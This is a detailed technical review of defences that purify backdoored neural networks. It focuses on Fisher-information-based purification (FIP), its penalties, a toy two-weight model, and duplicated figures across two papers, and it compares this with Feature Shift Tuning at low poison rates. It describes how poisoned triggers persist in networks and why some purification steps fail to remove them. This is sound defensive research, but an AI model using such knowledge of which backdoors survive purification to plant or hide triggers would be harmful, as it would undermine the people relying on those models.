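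Jastrzębski and colleagues had used nearly the same penalty several years earlier, calling it the Fisher penalty. As in FIP, they computed a fresh gradient for it every ten steps. Between updates they reused the most recent gradient, but the FIP paper doesn't specify whether FIP does this or leaves the penalty out. Karim and colleagues call their regulariser novel and don't cite this work, but the new part of FIP is its use of the penalty against backdoors.

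The earlier version differs in one respect that matters. Squaring the gradient of each image separately is slow, and Jastrzębski and colleagues found that it takes many samples to work well. They averaged the gradients over a batch of B images first and then squared the length of the average. That sounds like a different quantity, but with labels drawn from the network it has almost the same meaning. For such labels, the expected gradient on any image is zero:

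E[g] = Σ over y of p(y|x)·∇ log p(y|x) = ∇ Σ over y of p(y|x) = ∇1 = 0

The products of gradients from different images therefore average to zero, and only the squared lengths remain. The expected squared length of the batch average is Tr(F)/B, which is the desired penalty up to a constant factor.

If the labels come from the data, squaring the batch's average gradient to save time would go wrong. That average is the ordinary loss gradient, which is close to zero at any minimum, sharp or flat. FIP's formula avoids this problem by squaring each image's gradient separately, but an implementation that used the shortcut would penalise a different quantity.

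Using the labels in the data also changes the effect of the trace penalty, even when the trace is computed correctly, image by image. In the one-weight model with score wx, an image contributes (1 − p)²x² to the empirical Fisher, where p is the probability of the correct label. This contribution always falls as p rises, so the penalty, like the cross-entropy loss, can fall simply because the network fits the clean set better. Squaring the error, 1 − p, gives hard images extra influence. An image with an error of 0.27 contributes about 29 times as much as one with an error of 0.05 and the same x.

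The proper Fisher information, p(1 − p)x², is largest at p = 0.5 and falls towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. For an image that the model misclassifies, gradient descent on this penalty alone would therefore make the model more confident in its mistake. The shortcut is better in this respect for a defender who has trusted labels, but it weakens the link to the Hessian on which Lemma 1 depends.

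The Fisher penalty's success in ordinary training is only weak evidence for its use in FIP. Jastrzębski and colleagues trained networks from scratch with a learning rate 10 to 30 times too low, which reduces accuracy on new images. Adding the penalty recovered the lost accuracy. On CIFAR-10, for example, it raised test accuracy from 71.32% to 79.66%, compared with 76.94% for training with the best learning rate and no penalty. Penalizing the batch gradient computed with the dataset's labels reached 75.73%. The Fisher penalty outperformed that alternative in four of five tests, by 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points.

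However, the penalty closed the gap only if it was active early in training, whereas FIP applies it to a finished network. Jastrzębski and colleagues also found that the penalty slows the learning of wrongly labelled images more than that of correctly labelled ones. This might help when training a network on suspicious data, since many poisoned images have wrong labels. A defender who purifies a finished network uses a clean set, which contains no poisoned images whose learning the penalty could slow.

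### Holding on to the clean task

The retention penalty is elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017 to let a network learn a new task without forgetting an old one. Karim and colleagues call this term novel too, though the formula is the same. They use it to keep the network from forgetting ordinary classification.

The formula follows from the quadratic approximation of the loss. If the backdoored network is near a minimum of the clean loss, changing its weights from θ̄ to θ raises that loss by about ½(θ − θ̄)ᵀH(θ − θ̄). Replacing H with the Fisher matrix and ignoring everything off the diagonal gives

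½·Σᵢ F̄ᵢ·(θᵢ − θ̄ᵢ)²

With η_r = 1, the retention penalty would equal this estimate of the damage. Karim and colleagues set η_r to 5 on CIFAR-10, which makes the penalty five times the estimate.

The penalty pulls each weight back toward its original value, with gradient η_r·F̄ᵢ·(θᵢ − θ̄ᵢ). This gradient is zero at the start of purification because no weight has moved yet. Suppose η_r is 5 and the rest of the objective has a constant slope of 0.01 for each of two weights. A weight with a Fisher entry of 0.04 moves by 0.01/(5 × 0.04) = 0.05 before the penalty balances that slope, while a weight with an entry of 0.0004 can move by 5.

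Elastic weight consolidation is usually used when the old data are no longer available. FIP does have clean data to train on, but cross-entropy on 500 images can't determine 11 million weights, and many settings that fit those images would do badly on others. The penalty helps because it keeps the weights near their original values θ̄ᵢ, which the network learned from all 50,000 training images. How strongly it holds each weight, however, is determined by only the same 500 images.

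Karim and colleagues compute the Fisher entries on clean images so that the penalty preserves the clean task and not the backdoor. This works for a weight that serves only the backdoor, because its entry is zero and the penalty leaves it free to change. But a weight that serves both tasks is penalized heavily for changing because of its role in the clean task, and this also preserves its role in the backdoor. Experiments by Dunnett and colleagues suggest that backdoors depend heavily on such shared weights.

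### Settings and procedure

The settings for CIFAR-10 are a clean set of 500 images, 50 epochs, η_F = 0.001 and η_r = 5. The learning rate starts at 0.01 and drops to a tenth of that after 40 epochs. For the larger datasets, Karim and colleagues used more clean images and far fewer epochs:

| Dataset | Clean images | Epochs | Initial learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 500 (1%) | 50 | 0.01 |
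| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | about 1,180 (3%) | 50 | 0.01 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 5,000 (5%) | 15 | 0.01 |
| ImageNet | about 38,400 (3%) | 2 | 0.001 |

On CIFAR-10, purification with these settings goes as follows:

1. Save a copy of the backdoored network's weights. On the clean set, compute the diagonal Fisher entry of each weight: the mean, over the images, of the squared slope of log p(y|x).
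2. Draw a batch of clean images and compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss.
3. At every tenth step, also compute the gradient of Tr(F) by differentiating the squared gradient norm, and multiply it by 0.001.
4. For each weight, add the pull of its spring, which is 5 times its Fisher entry times the distance it has moved.
5. Move the weights a small step against the total.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for 50 epochs. The result is the purified network.

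Karim and colleagues trained the backdoored networks with batches of 128 images. At that batch size, 50 epochs take 200 steps, and FIP would compute the gradient of the trace only 20 times.

An η_F of 0.001 looks tiny, but a trace adds up contributions from millions of weights. The Hessian of the network with the BadNets backdoor had a trace of 6,625.8. If Tr(F) on the clean set were equally large, the trace penalty would start at 6.6, well above the loss of 2.30 for pure guessing. After purification, the Hessian's trace was 16.94, which corresponds to a penalty of 0.017. The real starting value was probably much lower than 6.6. The Hessian may have included triggered images, and the empirical Fisher is small on confident correct predictions. So it isn't clear how much the trace penalty contributes to a typical step. (The formula in the paper also adds up the cross-entropy over the clean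 set instead of averaging it. Taken literally, this would make both penalties 500 times weaker relative to the loss, but the experiments presumably used averages.)

Karim and colleagues don't explain how they chose 0.001 and 5. A defender can't measure ASR, so they would have to choose η_F by clean accuracy. That is a poor guide, because clean accuracy in the paper's tests was slightly higher without the trace penalty, and a defender who relied on it would set η_F to zero.

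### A model with two weights

The earlier logistic model with a patch detector, now with invented numbers that don't come from the FIP paper, shows when this objective can reach a trigger. The model computes

probability of label 1 = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), with score s = wx + vz

The class feature x is 1 for images whose true label is 1 and −1 for the others. The trigger feature z is 1 when the attacker's patch is present and 0 otherwise. Label 1 is the attacker's target, and the backdoored weights are w = 2 for x and v = 10 for z. An image with x = −1 and z = 0 has a score of −2, so the model gives label 1 a probability of 12% and classifies the image correctly. Adding the patch raises the score to −2 + 10 = 8 and the probability of label 1 to 99.97%.

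Suppose first that z is exactly 0 on every clean image. The probability of the correct label is then 0.881 on each of them, whatever the value of v. The three parts of the FIP objective have the following effects on v:

- The cross-entropy loss has no slope in v, just as in vanilla fine-tuning.
- The trace is the mean of (1 − p)²(x² + z²). With z = 0 this doesn't depend on v, so the trace penalty has no slope in v either.
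- The Fisher entry of v is 0, so the retention penalty leaves v free to move but doesn't push it anywhere.

All three gradients are zero, so v stays at 10 however long FIP runs and whatever the values of η_F and η_r. Weight decay would shrink v, but Karim and colleagues don't list it among the settings for FIP on CIFAR-10. At the strength they used for FT-SAM, and with a learning rate of 0.01, weight decay would reduce v by only 0.02% in 200 steps.

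Now suppose that z varies a little on clean images, because the patch detector also responds to ordinary corners and edges. Let it be 0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, independently of the class. In half of the images, vz pushes the score towards the correct label, and the size of the score is 2 + 1 = 3. In the other half, vz pushes the wrong way, and the size is 2 − 1 = 1. The model's errors are 0.047 in the first case and 0.269 in the second, so v does more harm than good. The mean slope of the loss with respect to v is

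0.1 × (0.269 − 0.047)/2 ≈ +0.011

The positive sign means that raising v raises the loss, so descent shrinks v. The model learns to ignore z because z carries no information about the class. The table compares the two cases, with Fisher entries computed from the labels in the data, as in FIP:

| Quantity on clean data | z always 0 | z = ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss gradient on w | −0.119 | −0.158 |
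| Loss gradient on v | 0 | +0.011 |
| Fisher entry of w | 0.014 | 0.037 |
| Fisher entry of v | 0 | 0.00037 |

In the second case, the retention penalty works as intended. The Fisher entry of the class weight is 100 times that of the trigger weight, so the penalty resists changes to the class weight 100 times as strongly. The trace penalty also helps shrink the trigger weight, but its effect is tiny. The gradient of Tr(F) with respect to v is about +0.005, and once multiplied by η_F = 0.001 it is some 2,000 times smaller than the gradient of the ordinary loss. Nearly all of the shrinkage therefore comes from the ordinary loss, which FIP shares with vanilla fine-tuning. A network with millions of weights has a much larger trace, so the relative size of the two gradients may be different there.

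This push is in the right direction, but the patch will keep deciding the answer until v falls below w. With a learning rate of 0.01, 200 steps of plain gradient descent lower v only from 10 to 9.98. If the descent continued until the forces balanced, with η_r = 5, w would settle at about 2.49 and v at about 7.16. The model would then still give label 1 a probability of 99% on a patched image with x = −1.

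The retention penalty is part of the problem, because it stops v long before zero, but removing it helps little. At first, w grows 14 times as fast as v shrinks. As w grows, the errors on clean images disappear, and so does the gradient on v. When w reaches 10, v has fallen only to about 9.4. By then, the model classifies clean images almost perfectly but has not unlearned the patch. The same thing happened when Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored network that already fitted its clean images.

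FIP lowers ASR on real networks far more than in this example, so their backdoors must be easier for it to disrupt than v. One plausible reason is that a real patch detector consists of many weights in several layers, and changes to early layers can disrupt its input even if its own weights have no gradient. The example still shows that FIP is badly equipped to remove a backdoor that relies on a neuron whose output is exactly zero on every clean image. The gradients of that neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are zero, as v's is when z is always 0, so their Fisher entries are zero too. ANP can activate such a neuron because it starts from random perturbations of the weights. FIP has no comparable step and depends on changes elsewhere in the network.

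### Fast FIP

Karim and colleagues also developed a variant, fast FIP, that adjusts far fewer parameters. They use the names FIP and fast FIP interchangeably in the paper, but the CIFAR-10 settings above and the ASR of 1.86% on BadNets are for fast FIP.

Fast FIP relies on singular value decomposition. Any matrix W of weights can be written as

W = UΣVᵀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each vⱼ is a pattern in the layer's input, each uⱼ is a pattern in its output, and the singular value σⱼ measures how strongly the first produces the second. The input patterns are perpendicular to one another, as are the output patterns. Fast FIP freezes the patterns and tunes only the singular values. It adds a shift δⱼ to each one and sets any negative result to zero, so the new values are max(σⱼ + δⱼ, 0). It can therefore strengthen, weaken or switch off an existing pattern, but can't create a new one or mix two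 together.

Karim and colleagues give the example of a convolutional layer with 128 input channels, 256 output channels and filters of 5 by 5 pixels, which has 256 × 128 × 5 × 5 = 819,200 weights. With one row for each output channel, these weights form a 256 × 3,200 matrix, which has 256 singular values. Fast FIP therefore tunes 256 numbers instead of 819,200, a 3,200-fold reduction.

A ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has about 4,300 singular values, slightly fewer than the 4,810 masks that ANP learns for the same kind of network. Both methods scale parts of a weight matrix. ANP scales its rows, one for each neuron, while fast FIP scales patterns that may extend over many neurons. Fast FIP should be less likely to overfit a small clean set because it has so few numbers to adjust.

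Fast FIP ran about 4.4 times as fast as FIP on all the weights, much less than a factor of 3,200. This excludes the 3.63 seconds that the decomposition takes for a ResNet-18. The smaller speedup is expected because each step still passes the images forward through every layer and the gradients back. If G is the gradient with respect to the full weight matrix, the gradient with respect to σⱼ is uⱼᵀGvⱼ, so a simple implementation computes all of G first. Fast FIP also doesn't save storage during purification. In the example layer, the frozen patterns take up 884,736 numbers, more than the original weights.

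Karim and colleagues write Tr(F) in the objective for fast FIP as before, without specifying whether F now refers to the weights or to the singular values. If it refers to the singular values, the trace covers only 256 of the 819,200 directions in which the example layer's weights could move, and Lemma 1 would limit the curvature only in those directions. A network could then have a low penalty but remain sharp in a direction that fast FIP neither measures nor changes.

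The two-weight model shows what the frozen patterns can cost. Its weights form a matrix with a single row, (2, 10), which has just one singular value:

σ = √(2² + 10²) ≈ 10.2, with input pattern (0.196, 0.981)

Changing σ scales both weights together, so v is always five times w. Halving σ gives (1, 5), and doubling it gives (4, 20). A patched image with x = −1 has a score of (0.981 − 0.196)σ = 0.785σ, which is positive for every σ above zero, so the patch still determines the prediction. Changing σ can disable the patch only by setting both weights to zero, which leaves a model that does no better than guessing.

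Descent even goes the wrong way. The gradient on σ combines the gradients on w and v in the proportions of the input pattern. For z = ±0.1 it is

0.196 × (−0.158) + 0.981 × 0.011 ≈ −0.020

The class weight outweighs the trigger weight in this sum, so fast FIP increases σ and makes the response to the patch stronger.

A real layer has many singular values, and the outcome depends on how the trigger lines up with the input patterns. Suppose a layer has two neurons with weights (2, 10) and (2, −10) on the class feature and the trigger feature. Pruning can't separate the two features because each neuron responds to both. The decomposition separates them into two input patterns, one with only the trigger feature and a singular value of 14.1, and the other with only the class feature and a singular value of 2.8. Reducing the larger singular value to zero removes the trigger and leaves the class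 feature unchanged.

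## What the FIP experiments report, and how far they can be relied on

Judging by the two-weight model, some backdoors could resist FIP. In the experiments that Karim and colleagues report, however, FIP reduced ASR to a few percent against most attacks and usually lowered clean accuracy less than other defences did. There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. Most of the removal happened even without the trace penalty, which is supposed to remove the backdoor. And many figures in the 2024 paper also appear in the group's 2023 paper on NGF, but as results for different methods.

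### Four image datasets

On CIFAR-10, the tests cover 14 attacks but only 12 kinds of trigger, because Trojan and the input-aware attack each appear in two versions. One version has a single target class, and the other shifts every class to the next one, so that a frog with the trigger is classified as a horse. The poison rate was 10% for most attacks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and 5% on Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet. For the clean-label attacks SIG and CLB, it was 80%, presumably of the target class.

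The table compares FIP with its two closest competitors, FT-SAM and Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP). RNP makes the network unlearn, lets it partly recover and then prunes filters. Each entry gives the average drop in ASR, then the average drop in ACC, both in percentage points.

| Dataset (number of attacks) | FT-SAM | RNP | FIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (14) | 94.29 / 4.53 | 92.06 / 2.95 | 95.86 / 2.28 |
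| GTSRB (11) | 96.07 / 3.58 | 93.35 / 3.15 | 97.51 / 1.47 |
| Tiny ImageNet (9) | 93.91 / 5.85 | 92.69 / 4.58 | 96.10 / 3.08 |
| ImageNet (11) | 94.80 / 4.24 | 89.37 / 3.66 | 95.44 / 2.40 |

FIP has the best average in every row, but the methods differ little in ASR. On CIFAR-10, even the weakest of the six defences in the main comparison lowered ASR by more than 90 points. On ImageNet, the average ASR was 2.2% after FIP and 2.9% after FT-SAM. The difference in clean accuracy is more substantial, with FIP losing only about half as much as FT-SAM on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB.

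FIP wasn't best in every comparison. On CIFAR-10, FT-SAM left a lower ASR than FIP (3.68% against 4.24%) for ISSBA, another name for SSBA, and RNP preserved slightly more clean accuracy for WaNet. Each result is a single number, with no spread over repeated runs. The 9,000 test images are enough to measure an ASR of 1.86% to within about 0.3 points, but not to show how much the ASR would change if another network were trained and purified. A difference of a point or less is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

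The hardest attack to remove on CIFAR-10 was CBA, the composite attack, whose trigger is a mixture of features from ordinary classes. FIP left its ASR at 14.60%, compared with an average of 2.6% for the other 13 attacks. FIP left a similar ASR in tests on photographs with several labelled objects, where the trigger was a particular combination, such as a car, a person and a truck. ASR fell from about 85% to between 13.8% and 16.1% in these tests, depending on the dataset. The network also has to recognise cars and people for its ordinary task, so these backdoors probably use many of the same weights, which FIP's retention penalty protects.

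Purification also lowered the clean accuracy of networks that had no backdoor. FIP reduced it from 95.21% to 94.10% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.06% to 75.51% on ImageNet. FT-SAM reduced it more on ImageNet, to 71.63%.

### Other architectures and other kinds of data

Karim and colleagues also tested FIP on VGG-16, EfficientNet and a small vision transformer, with four attacks on each. ASR ended between 1.36% and 3.63%. For the input-aware attack on the transformer, it was 1.48%, whereas the masks that Dunnett and colleagues learned for transformers left ASR at 67% or higher against that attack. This hints that adjusting weights suits transformers better than masking them, but each group trained its own networks, and Karim and colleagues didn't include any other defence in this test.

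Outside still images, the results are more mixed:

- **Video.** On UCF-101, a dataset of human actions, FIP lowered ASR from 81.3% to 12.1% and ACC from 75.6% to 72.4%. FT-SAM left 14.7% and 71.3%.
- **3D point clouds.** Against a clean-label attack on a classifier of 3D shapes, ASR fell from 66.0% to 19.4%, slightly worse than FT-SAM's 18.6%. FIP kept 1.5 points more clean accuracy.
- **Translation.** In a network that translates between English and German, a trigger word such as "bb" produced an unrelated sentence chosen by the attacker. The measure here is BLEU, which scores the overlap between a network's output and a reference text. On sentences with the trigger, where a high score means that the attack works, FIP lowered it from 99.2 to 3.0. On clean sentences it fell only from 27.0 to 26.6.

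For the translation test, the defender set aside 10% of the data and trained on altered sentences, some with words deleted and others paraphrased. The comparison includes RNP, which left a score of 5.2 on the triggered sentences. It doesn't include ordinary fine-tuning on the altered sentences, so it isn't clear how much of the result is due to FIP.

### A fivefold speedup

In the conference version of the paper, Karim and colleagues report that fast FIP purified a CIFAR-10 network in 20.8 seconds on a consumer graphics card. FT-SAM took 98.1 seconds and ANP 118.1, so they describe FIP as almost five times as fast as FT-SAM.

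With the time for the singular value decomposition included, FT-SAM took 4.0 times as long as fast FIP. Much of this advantage comes from the number of epochs, which was 50 for FIP and 100 for FT-SAM. Per epoch, fast FIP took 0.42 seconds and FT-SAM took 0.98. FIP on all the weights took 91.7 seconds in total, so if it also ran for 50 epochs, each epoch took nearly twice as long as one of FT-SAM's. The paper doesn't show how FT-SAM would do with 50 epochs, and a fair comparison of speed would measure how long each method takes to reach the same ASR. In any case, two minutes is very little time compared with training the network.

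### Ten clean images

FIP seems more useful when clean data are scarce. Karim and colleagues reduced the clean set for the BadNets network in steps from 500 images to ten, one per class. Each entry gives ASR, then ACC, in percent:

| Clean images | ANP | FT-SAM | FIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64.73 / 56.28 | 10.46 / 74.10 | 7.38 / 83.82 |
| 50 | 13.66 / 83.99 | 8.51 / 83.63 | 5.91 / 86.82 |
| 500 | 2.84 / 85.96 | 3.74 / 86.17 | 1.86 / 89.32 |

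The untreated network had an accuracy of 92.96%, so FIP with ten images lost nine points and FT-SAM lost almost 19. A nine-point loss isn't negligible, but the result is impressive for a method that sees only one image per class. It could be because Fast FIP adjusts only a few thousand numbers, or because the retention penalty keeps the weights near their old values. An ablation with ten images would help to separate these explanations, but the paper's ablation uses the usual 500.

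The accuracy loss for FT-SAM is plausible, since Dunnett and colleagues found a median reduction of 19.0% with two images per class. The ANP result is harder to reconcile with theirs, because ANP reduced accuracy by 37 points in the FIP experiments but typically didn't reduce it in their tests.

BadNets is also the easiest backdoor to remove by fine-tuning in several of the earlier experiments, so the result with ten images may not carry over to Blend or CBA. Karim and colleagues tested Blend and Trojan at higher poison rates, but with the full clean set. At a poison rate of 50%, FIP lowered the ASR of Blend from 100% to 2.21%, but it also lowered ACC from 83.28% to 76.37%. For BadNets at the same rate, ASR was 4.53% after FIP, and ACC fell by 2.8 points.

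### How much does the trace penalty add?

Karim and colleagues removed the penalties one at a time to find out what each contributes. The table gives ASR and ACC, in percent, for BadNets and averaged over all eight attacks tested.

| Version | BadNets | Average of eight attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 / 92.96 | 99.7 / 91.9 |
| Fast FIP without the trace penalty | 5.54 / 90.62 | 4.6 / 90.0 |
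| Fast FIP without the retention penalty | 1.50 / 87.28 | 1.4 / 86.9 |
| Complete fast FIP | 1.86 / 89.32 | 1.5 / 89.6 |
| FIP on all weights | 1.72 / 89.19 | 1.8 / 89.1 |

The retention penalty works as intended, and a defender would almost always want it. On BadNets, it raises clean accuracy by about two points and ASR by only 0.36 points, and the trade-off is even better on average.

On BadNets, the attack success rate (ASR) falls by 98.14 points in total, 94.46 of them without the trace penalty. Adding the penalty lowers ASR by the other 3.68 points and lowers clean accuracy by 1.30 points. The penalty's small contribution fits poorly with the method's main idea, that flattening the loss removes backdoors.

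The trace penalty looks more useful when its effect is counted in images. The trigger still works on about 500 of the 9,000 test images without the penalty and on about 170 with it, a difference that might matter a lot to an attacker who can try several images. The penalty also helped against all eight attacks, although it lengthened purification by 44% (from 14.4 to 20.8 seconds).

The ablation doesn't include a version with neither penalty, which would show what training the singular values achieves by itself. The closest comparison is vanilla fine-tuning of all the weights, which left ASR at 6.87% and ACC at 87.65% on BadNets. Against Blend, it left ASR at 4.81%, far lower than in the tests by Zhu and colleagues. The backdoors in the FIP experiments seem unusually easy to remove, at least with these settings. A test on backdoors that resist vanilla fine-tuning would be much more informative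 about the trace penalty.

### Do patched frogs become frogs again?

Karim and colleagues also measured the label correction rate, the percentage of triggered images that the network assigns to their true class. The rate was zero before purification.

After FIP purified the network attacked with BadNets, its accuracy was 86.82% on patched images and 89.32% on ordinary ones, so the patch had almost no effect. This is consistent with a plot of the network's internal features, in which patched images formed their own cluster before purification and joined the clusters of their true classes afterwards.

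For SIG, the attack with a stripe pattern, the main results give an ASR of 0.92%, one of FIP's best, but the label correction rate was only 55.18%. The purified network therefore assigned about 44% of the striped images to a class that was neither the true one nor the attacker's, compared with an error rate of about 13% on clean images.

The stripes may simply make the images hard to recognise, because the attack mixes them into the whole picture. The other defences also had trouble with SIG, with rates between 39.46% for I-BAU and 57.64% for FT-SAM, which supports that explanation. Settling the question would require testing the same striped images on a network without a backdoor, which the paper doesn't report doing.

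Averaged over 12 attacks, the label correction rate was 79.4% for FIP, 78.2% for FT-SAM and 76.0% for vanilla fine-tuning. FIP's lead on this stricter measure is small, and FT-SAM did better than FIP against three of the attacks.

### The same figures under different names

FIP and NGF are different algorithms that adjust different parts of the network. Even so, the curvature results that Karim and colleagues gave for NGF in 2023 reappear in the 2024 paper as results for FIP:

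| Attack | Largest eigenvalue | Hessian trace | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2.79 | 16.94 | 1.86 |
| Blend | 2.43 | 16.18 | 0.38 |
| Trojan | 2.74 | 17.32 | 2.64 |
| Input-aware | 1.19 | 8.36 | 1.17 |

All 12 numbers are the same in both papers, but the clean accuracies differ for three of the four attacks, each time by a whole number of percentage points. For BadNets, for example, clean accuracy is 88.32% with NGF and 89.32% with FIP.

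The two papers agree on the networks before purification, which isn't suspicious because the group may well have used the same backdoored networks twice. The results of the competing defences are harder to explain. The next table shows the BadNets results on CIFAR-10, again as ASR and ACC. Adversarial Weight Masking (AWM) is a relative of ANP that perturbs the images instead of the weights.

| Defence | 2023 paper | 2024 paper |
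|---|---|---|
| Vanilla fine-tuning | 4.87 / 85.92 | 6.87 / 87.65 |
| ANP | 2.84 / 85.96 | 6.87 / 86.92 |
| I-BAU | 9.72 / 87.85 | 2.84 / 85.96 |
| AWM | 4.34 / 86.17 | 9.72 / 87.85 |
| FT-SAM | not in the main comparison | 3.74 / 86.17 |

The two numbers reported for ANP in 2023 appear under I-BAU in 2024, and the two reported for I-BAU in 2023 appear under AWM in 2024. The clean accuracy reported for AWM in 2023 appears under FT-SAM in 2024.

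The pattern extends well beyond BadNets. Thirteen attacks on CIFAR-10 appear in both papers. For each of them, one can compare a defence's results in 2023 with those of the defence one column further along in 2024. Many of the figures are equal, and many others differ by exactly 1.00, 2.00 or some other whole number of percentage points:

| Label in 2023 | Label in 2024 | ASR: equal / whole number apart / other | ACC: equal / whole number apart / other |
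|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla fine-tuning | ANP | 0 / 13 / 0 | 4 / 9 / 0 |
| ANP | I-BAU | 2 / 11 / 0 | 12 / 0 / 1 |
| I-BAU | AWM | 5 / 6 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 3 |
| AWM | FT-SAM | 6 / 2 / 5 | 9 / 2 / 2 |

Two unrelated percentages have the same two decimals about once in 100 cases. About one of these 104 pairs would therefore match by chance, but 91 do. For the composite attack, for example, AWM's ASR is 38.81% in 2023 and FT-SAM's is 18.81% in 2024.

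The clearest case is in the tests with high poison rates, which cover three attacks at three poison rates and so give 18 values of ASR and ACC for each defence. All 18 values in the 2023 paper's ANP row appear in the 2024 paper's AWM row. The text of the 2024 paper still discusses one of them, an ASR of 29.96% on Blend, as a result for ANP.

Some results are also inconsistent within the 2024 paper. For ANP on BadNets with 500 clean images, the main comparison reports an ASR of 6.87% and an ACC of 86.92%, but the test with smaller clean sets reports 2.84% and 85.96%. The main comparison lists this second pair as the result for I-BAU. FIP's ASR on SIG is 0.92% in the main comparison but 0.12% in the ablation and the curvature measurements, which is also the 2023 figure for NGF. On GTSRB, the FIP results listed for WaNet in the main comparison appear under ISSBA in the appendix, and vice versa.

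The version Karim and colleagues published at CCS, a major computer security conference, has the same numbers and labels in these tables, so the problems aren't limited to the longer preprint. The numbers alone don't show how the matches arose.

### Which conclusions the matches weaken

The curvature measurements are affected most. The 2024 paper uses them to show that FIP moves a network to a flatter minimum, but the same values can't be independent measurements of two different algorithms. They may be correct for one of the two, but a reader can't tell which. This also somewhat weakens the evidence for the broader pattern that flatter networks had a lower ASR, since the flattest networks in that comparison were the ones labelled FIP.

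The ranking of the defences is no more reliable. The same ASR of 9.72% is listed for I-BAU in one paper and for AWM in the other, so the tables can't show which of the two is better. This problem directly affects FIP's main selling point, that it loses less clean accuracy than FT-SAM, because nine of FT-SAM's 13 clean accuracies on CIFAR-10 are the ones listed for AWM in 2023. Other groups' tests of FT-SAM give a better idea of how much clean accuracy it loses.

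On ImageNet, the ASR reported for BadNets after purification with ANP is 43.31% in the 2023 paper but 6.97% in the 2024 paper, although the network had the same ASR and ACC before purification in both. ANP either fails badly on a large dataset or comes within about five points of FIP, depending on which figure is right.

The ablation is somewhat more reliable. The versions without one of the penalties have no matching rows in the 2023 paper, but the ASRs for complete FIP are the same as NGF's on all seven attacks that both papers cover. The estimate that the trace penalty removes another 3.68 points on BadNets is therefore only as reliable as the complete FIP result for that attack. The finding that most of the removal happens without the trace penalty doesn't depend on that result, because it comes from comparing the untreated network with the version without the trace penalty.

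The 2023 paper has no counterpart to the results for video, point clouds, translation or RNP, so the comparison gives no specific reason to doubt them. But they come from the same set of experiments as the other results, so a lead of one or two points is weak evidence.

It is still plausible that FIP removes many backdoors, because its objective includes ordinary fine-tuning on clean images, which often removes them on its own. The matching figures are not evidence that the method can't work. But we can't tell from the published tables whether it works better than older methods or ones that need less computation. Karim and colleagues have made their code public, so other researchers can test this by running FIP and its competitors several times on the same newly backdoored networks, with the same clean images.

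## Independent tests with fewer poisoned samples, other clean data and stricter measures

Most of the networks in the FIP experiments had learned from thousands of poisoned images, and the defender's clean images resembled the ones used in training. Other groups have varied both conditions, but they tested related and competing methods, not FIP itself. Fine-tuning that works at a 10% poison rate often fails at 1%, and using clean images from another source can lower accuracy by ten points. The usual two scores, ASR and ACC, also don't measure some of the damage.

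### A tenth of the poison

In the running example, the attacker poisoned 5,000 of 50,000 images. An attacker who can only slip images into someone else's dataset may poison far fewer. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, planted four kinds of backdoor in ResNet-18 networks at poison rates from 0.5% to 20%. They then fine-tuned the networks on clean CIFAR-10 images in two ways, updating only the last layer or all the layers.

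At a poisoning rate of 10% (or 5% for the clean-label attack CLB), both versions worked. Tuning the last layer alone brought ASR below 5% for every attack and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.5 points. In contrast, Karim and colleagues had found that ordinary fine-tuning of the last layer left ASR at 98.27% for BadNets. Min and colleagues used learning rates of 0.3 to 0.7 for that layer, compared with 0.01 to 0.03 for whole networks. Their results support the suspicion that the earlier attempt failed largely because its steps were too small.

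At lower poison rates, larger steps no longer helped. The table gives ASR in percent at a poison rate of 1%. The last two columns show variants that replace the last layer with random weights before fine-tuning.

| Backdoor | No treatment | Last layer tuned | All layers tuned | New last layer, frozen; the rest tuned | New last layer; all layers tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 100 | 99.83 | 3.18 | 16.72 |
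| Blend | 98.12 | 98.98 | 82.36 | 8.50 | 61.23 |
| SSBA | 79.54 | 82.39 | 30.16 | 5.58 | 21.04 |
| CLB | 99.16 | 99.98 | 94.83 | 64.97 | 89.86 |
| Average ACC | 94.7 | 94.2 | 92.6 | 91.8 | 93.6 |

BadNets, which looked like the easiest backdoor to remove in several earlier experiments, survived ordinary fine-tuning almost untouched.

Min and colleagues explain this by the features that the network passes to its last layer. They plotted these features in two dimensions for networks with the Blend backdoor. At a 10% poison rate, the images with the trigger formed a separate cluster, well away from the real members of the attacker's class. At 1%, the two groups were mixed together. If patched frogs form a separate cluster, changing the last layer can stop the network from classifying them as airplanes while it still classifies real airplanes correctly. But if their features are mixed with those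 of airplanes, no last layer can separate the two, and the earlier layers have to change.

The last two columns of the table fit this explanation. A frozen random last layer forces the earlier layers to produce new features, and ASR fell much further with it than when the last layer could also adapt. But replacing a layer also moves the network far from its old weights and produces large errors on the clean images, so the experiment doesn't isolate feature overlap as the cause. The plots come from a single attack and don't explain why fewer poisoned images should lead to more overlap.

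Karim and colleagues used poison rates of 5% or more in their main image tests of FIP, and treated rates of 25 to 50% as the hard case. More poison does make a backdoor harder to remove in one sense, since FIP lost more clean accuracy at 50%. But for fine-tuning in general, lower poison rates seem to be harder, and FIP may be especially weak at them. If the same weights respond to the trigger and recognise airplanes, for example, they have large Fisher entries on clean images, so the retention penalty limits how much they change.

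### Pushing the last layer away from its old weights

Feature Shift Tuning (FST), the method that Min and colleagues developed from these experiments, starts with a random last layer and tunes the whole network. Let w be the weights of the last layer, w₀ their values in the backdoored network and θ all the other weights. FST solves

min over θ and w of [ L(θ, w) + α·⟨w, w₀⟩ ], where ‖w‖ = ‖w₀‖

Here ⟨w, w₀⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of corresponding weights, and α is 0.2 on CIFAR-10. After each step, FST rescales w to its original length. Without this constraint, the method could lower the penalty forever by making w larger. With the length fixed,

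‖w − w₀‖² = 2‖w₀‖² − 2⟨w, w₀⟩

so a smaller inner product means a greater distance from the old last layer. FIP's retention penalty does the reverse and charges for distance, at least for weights that matter on clean images.

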